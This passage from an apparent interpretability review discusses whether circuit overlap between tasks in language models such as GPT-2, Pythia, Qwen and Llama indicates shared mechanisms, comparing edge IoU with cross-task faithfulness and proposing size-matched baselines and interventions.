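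In these models, circuits for the same rule had an IoU of 0.79. Circuits for different rules had an IoU of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes, so their overlap was above chance even though the rules relied on different groups of components. Circuits were 58% accurate under the other rule and almost 100% accurate under their own. Guessing would be about 50% accurate, since the score compares the answers that the two rules give. Here, cross-condition transfer correctly showed that the mechanisms differed, while overlap above a size-only null would have wrongly suggested a shared one.

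### Similar overlap with and without transfer

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared overlap with transfer on a larger scale. They wrote several versions of each of four tasks, varying their complexity, wording or subject matter. The tasks were IOI, addition, sequence completion and entity binding, which is much like entity tracking. They tested 136 pairs of versions in GPT-2 Small and in 7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models.

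A transfer counted as a failure if the transferred circuit did worse than the target version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The overlaps were measured between circuits made up of the top 5% of edges.

| Result | Pairs | Median edge IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one circuit transferred | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither circuit transferred | 7 | 0.45 |

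The difference between 0.54 and 0.45 is in the expected direction but small, and the lower figure comes from only seven pairs. Random circuits of this size would have an IoU of about 0.026. Even the pairs that failed in both directions typically overlapped about 18 times as much as chance, sharing 62% of their edges, so no null model based on circuit size would distinguish these groups.

Transfer in only one direction was the most common result. Circuit size cannot explain it, because all the circuits within a model have the same size here. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, the large hypernymy circuit probably did better on other tasks partly because of its size. Rai and colleagues suggest that one-way transfer may occur because one version's mechanism includes the other's, or because two different mechanisms partly overlap.

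Overlap did track transfer in one ordered series of tasks. In Qwen, entity-binding prompts asked about one of eight objects, each in a different position. The IoU between circuits was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and last. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Overlap may therefore be a useful guide to transfer within a family of similar tasks, even if no single cutoff works across all tasks.

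Rai and colleagues also showed that one circuit can be faithful to two tasks without containing a single mechanism for both. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as each task's own circuit.

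Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% belonged to both of the separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit and 2% to neither. The mixed circuit seems to combine two mechanisms, which would help explain its success. Since all the circuits are the same size, the two separate circuits must share at least 28% of their edges. That is more than five times the 5% expected by chance, yet neither circuit could do the other's task.

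### Circuit size and cross-task faithfulness

The mixed circuit shows why high cross-task faithfulness also needs a baseline. A large circuit for task A may score high faithfulness on task B because it happens to contain B's separate mechanism. In the extreme case, the whole network has a faithfulness of 1 on every task.

Circuit size seems to affect real results. Hanna and colleagues found that the large circuits for hypernymy and Colored Objects were among the best at performing other tasks, although the equally large circuit for entity tracking was not. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for less common tokens had more edges than those for common ones. These larger circuits achieved 92% accuracy on common tokens, while the smaller circuits achieved only 72% on less common tokens. When *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement, where circuits for rarer words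 were not consistently larger, the accuracy gap reversed in four of the five models.

The simplest control is to compare circuits of equal size. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, from October 2026, does this for some of its circuits. The study covers ten tasks in five models and separates the ability a task requires from the way the prompt is written:

- Calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and answer in digits.
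- Calculate "two times one plus three" and answer in words.
- Spell out "2 * 1 + 3" without calculating it.
- Identify which part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first.
- Identify the head word of the lowest constituent in a sentence such as "many students study".

The two calculation tasks had similar circuits despite their different vocabulary. Spelling out an expression and calculating it had different circuits, although both tasks started from the same expression. The arithmetic circuits did not support the linguistic tasks, even when the arithmetic and linguistic tasks required the model to parse a similar structure. Task domain explained most of the similarity in both overlap and cross-task faithfulness.

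These comparisons make shared vocabulary an unlikely cause of the similarity between arithmetic circuits. The separation from language agrees with the cross-task faithfulness results for formal and functional tasks, although arithmetic is only one functional ability. The main analysis is limited because it scores only the first token of each answer. To start spelling out "2 * 1 + 3", the model only has to produce "two", so the circuit for this task may process little of the rest of the expression.

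For the fixed-size circuits, the study also divides cross-task faithfulness by the faithfulness of the target task's own circuit. This adjusts for tasks that need more edges, but it can exaggerate weak results. If a task's own circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.20, another task's circuit with a raw faithfulness of 0.12 scores 0.60. The paper therefore recommends checking the raw values too.

Equal sizes still leave the effect of generally important edges. Random circuits of the same size are a weak baseline for this. In the copying experiment, every discovered circuit did better than all 100 of them. Circuits of the same size for unrelated tasks, preferably in the same prompt format, provide a better baseline. If U is an unrelated task, a rescaled measure is

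(F(A → B) − F(U → B)) / (F(B → B) − F(U → B))

with F(U → B) averaged over several unrelated tasks.

The choice of baseline can change a rescaled score substantially. In Sheng and Fu's results on formal proofs, the right rules' circuits preserved 93% of correct predictions, other rules' circuits preserved 77%, and matched random circuits preserved 30%. If another circuit preserved 85%, its rescaled score would be (85 − 30)/(93 − 30) = 0.87 with the random circuits as the baseline, but (85 − 77)/(93 − 77) = 0.50 with the other rules' circuits as the baseline.

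The way researchers run a circuit can also increase its effective size. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search did not select. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that keeping them all raised the accuracy of the edges common to all groups in Pythia-1.4B from 12% to about 97%. A claim about shared edges therefore needs a test that keeps only those edges.

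### What high overlap supports

High overlap supports a claim about location. If it exceeds a strict null and comes close to the split-half ceiling, the two tasks depend on many of the same units, more than the units' general importance would predict. Damaging or editing those units for one task will then probably affect the other.

High overlap also makes a shared mechanism more likely, but how much more depends on how often tasks with different mechanisms overlap as much. The results for addition and entity binding, and for the models with two rules, show that such tasks can overlap well above chance. The uncertainty is greatest for large units such as MLP blocks.

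Showing that shared units reflect a shared mechanism, not just a shared location, requires intervening on them. A researcher can copy their activations from one task to the other, or use their role in one task to predict the effect of changing them in the other. Intervening on matched control units should have a much smaller effect. If the intervention works for only some of the shared units, the claim of a shared mechanism should cover only those.

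### What low overlap supports

Low overlap is weak evidence without further tests. Noisy scores, unequal circuit sizes, small units and different discovery methods can all reduce it. Redundancy can also reduce it, as in the two IOI circuits from Chen and colleagues.

The case for different mechanisms is stronger if each task's circuit is stable, the two circuits are the same size and come from the same method, and each circuit fails on the other task. Even then, the tasks may share some steps, because a circuit can fail when it lacks a single essential edge. Testing the shared part separately, with each task's remaining units left intact, would help show whether it has the same function in both tasks.

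Low overlap between stable circuits can also mean that a network carries out the same kind of operation in two places. For example, two separate sets of heads could both copy a word from the prompt. The two circuits would then implement the same algorithm without sharing any heads.
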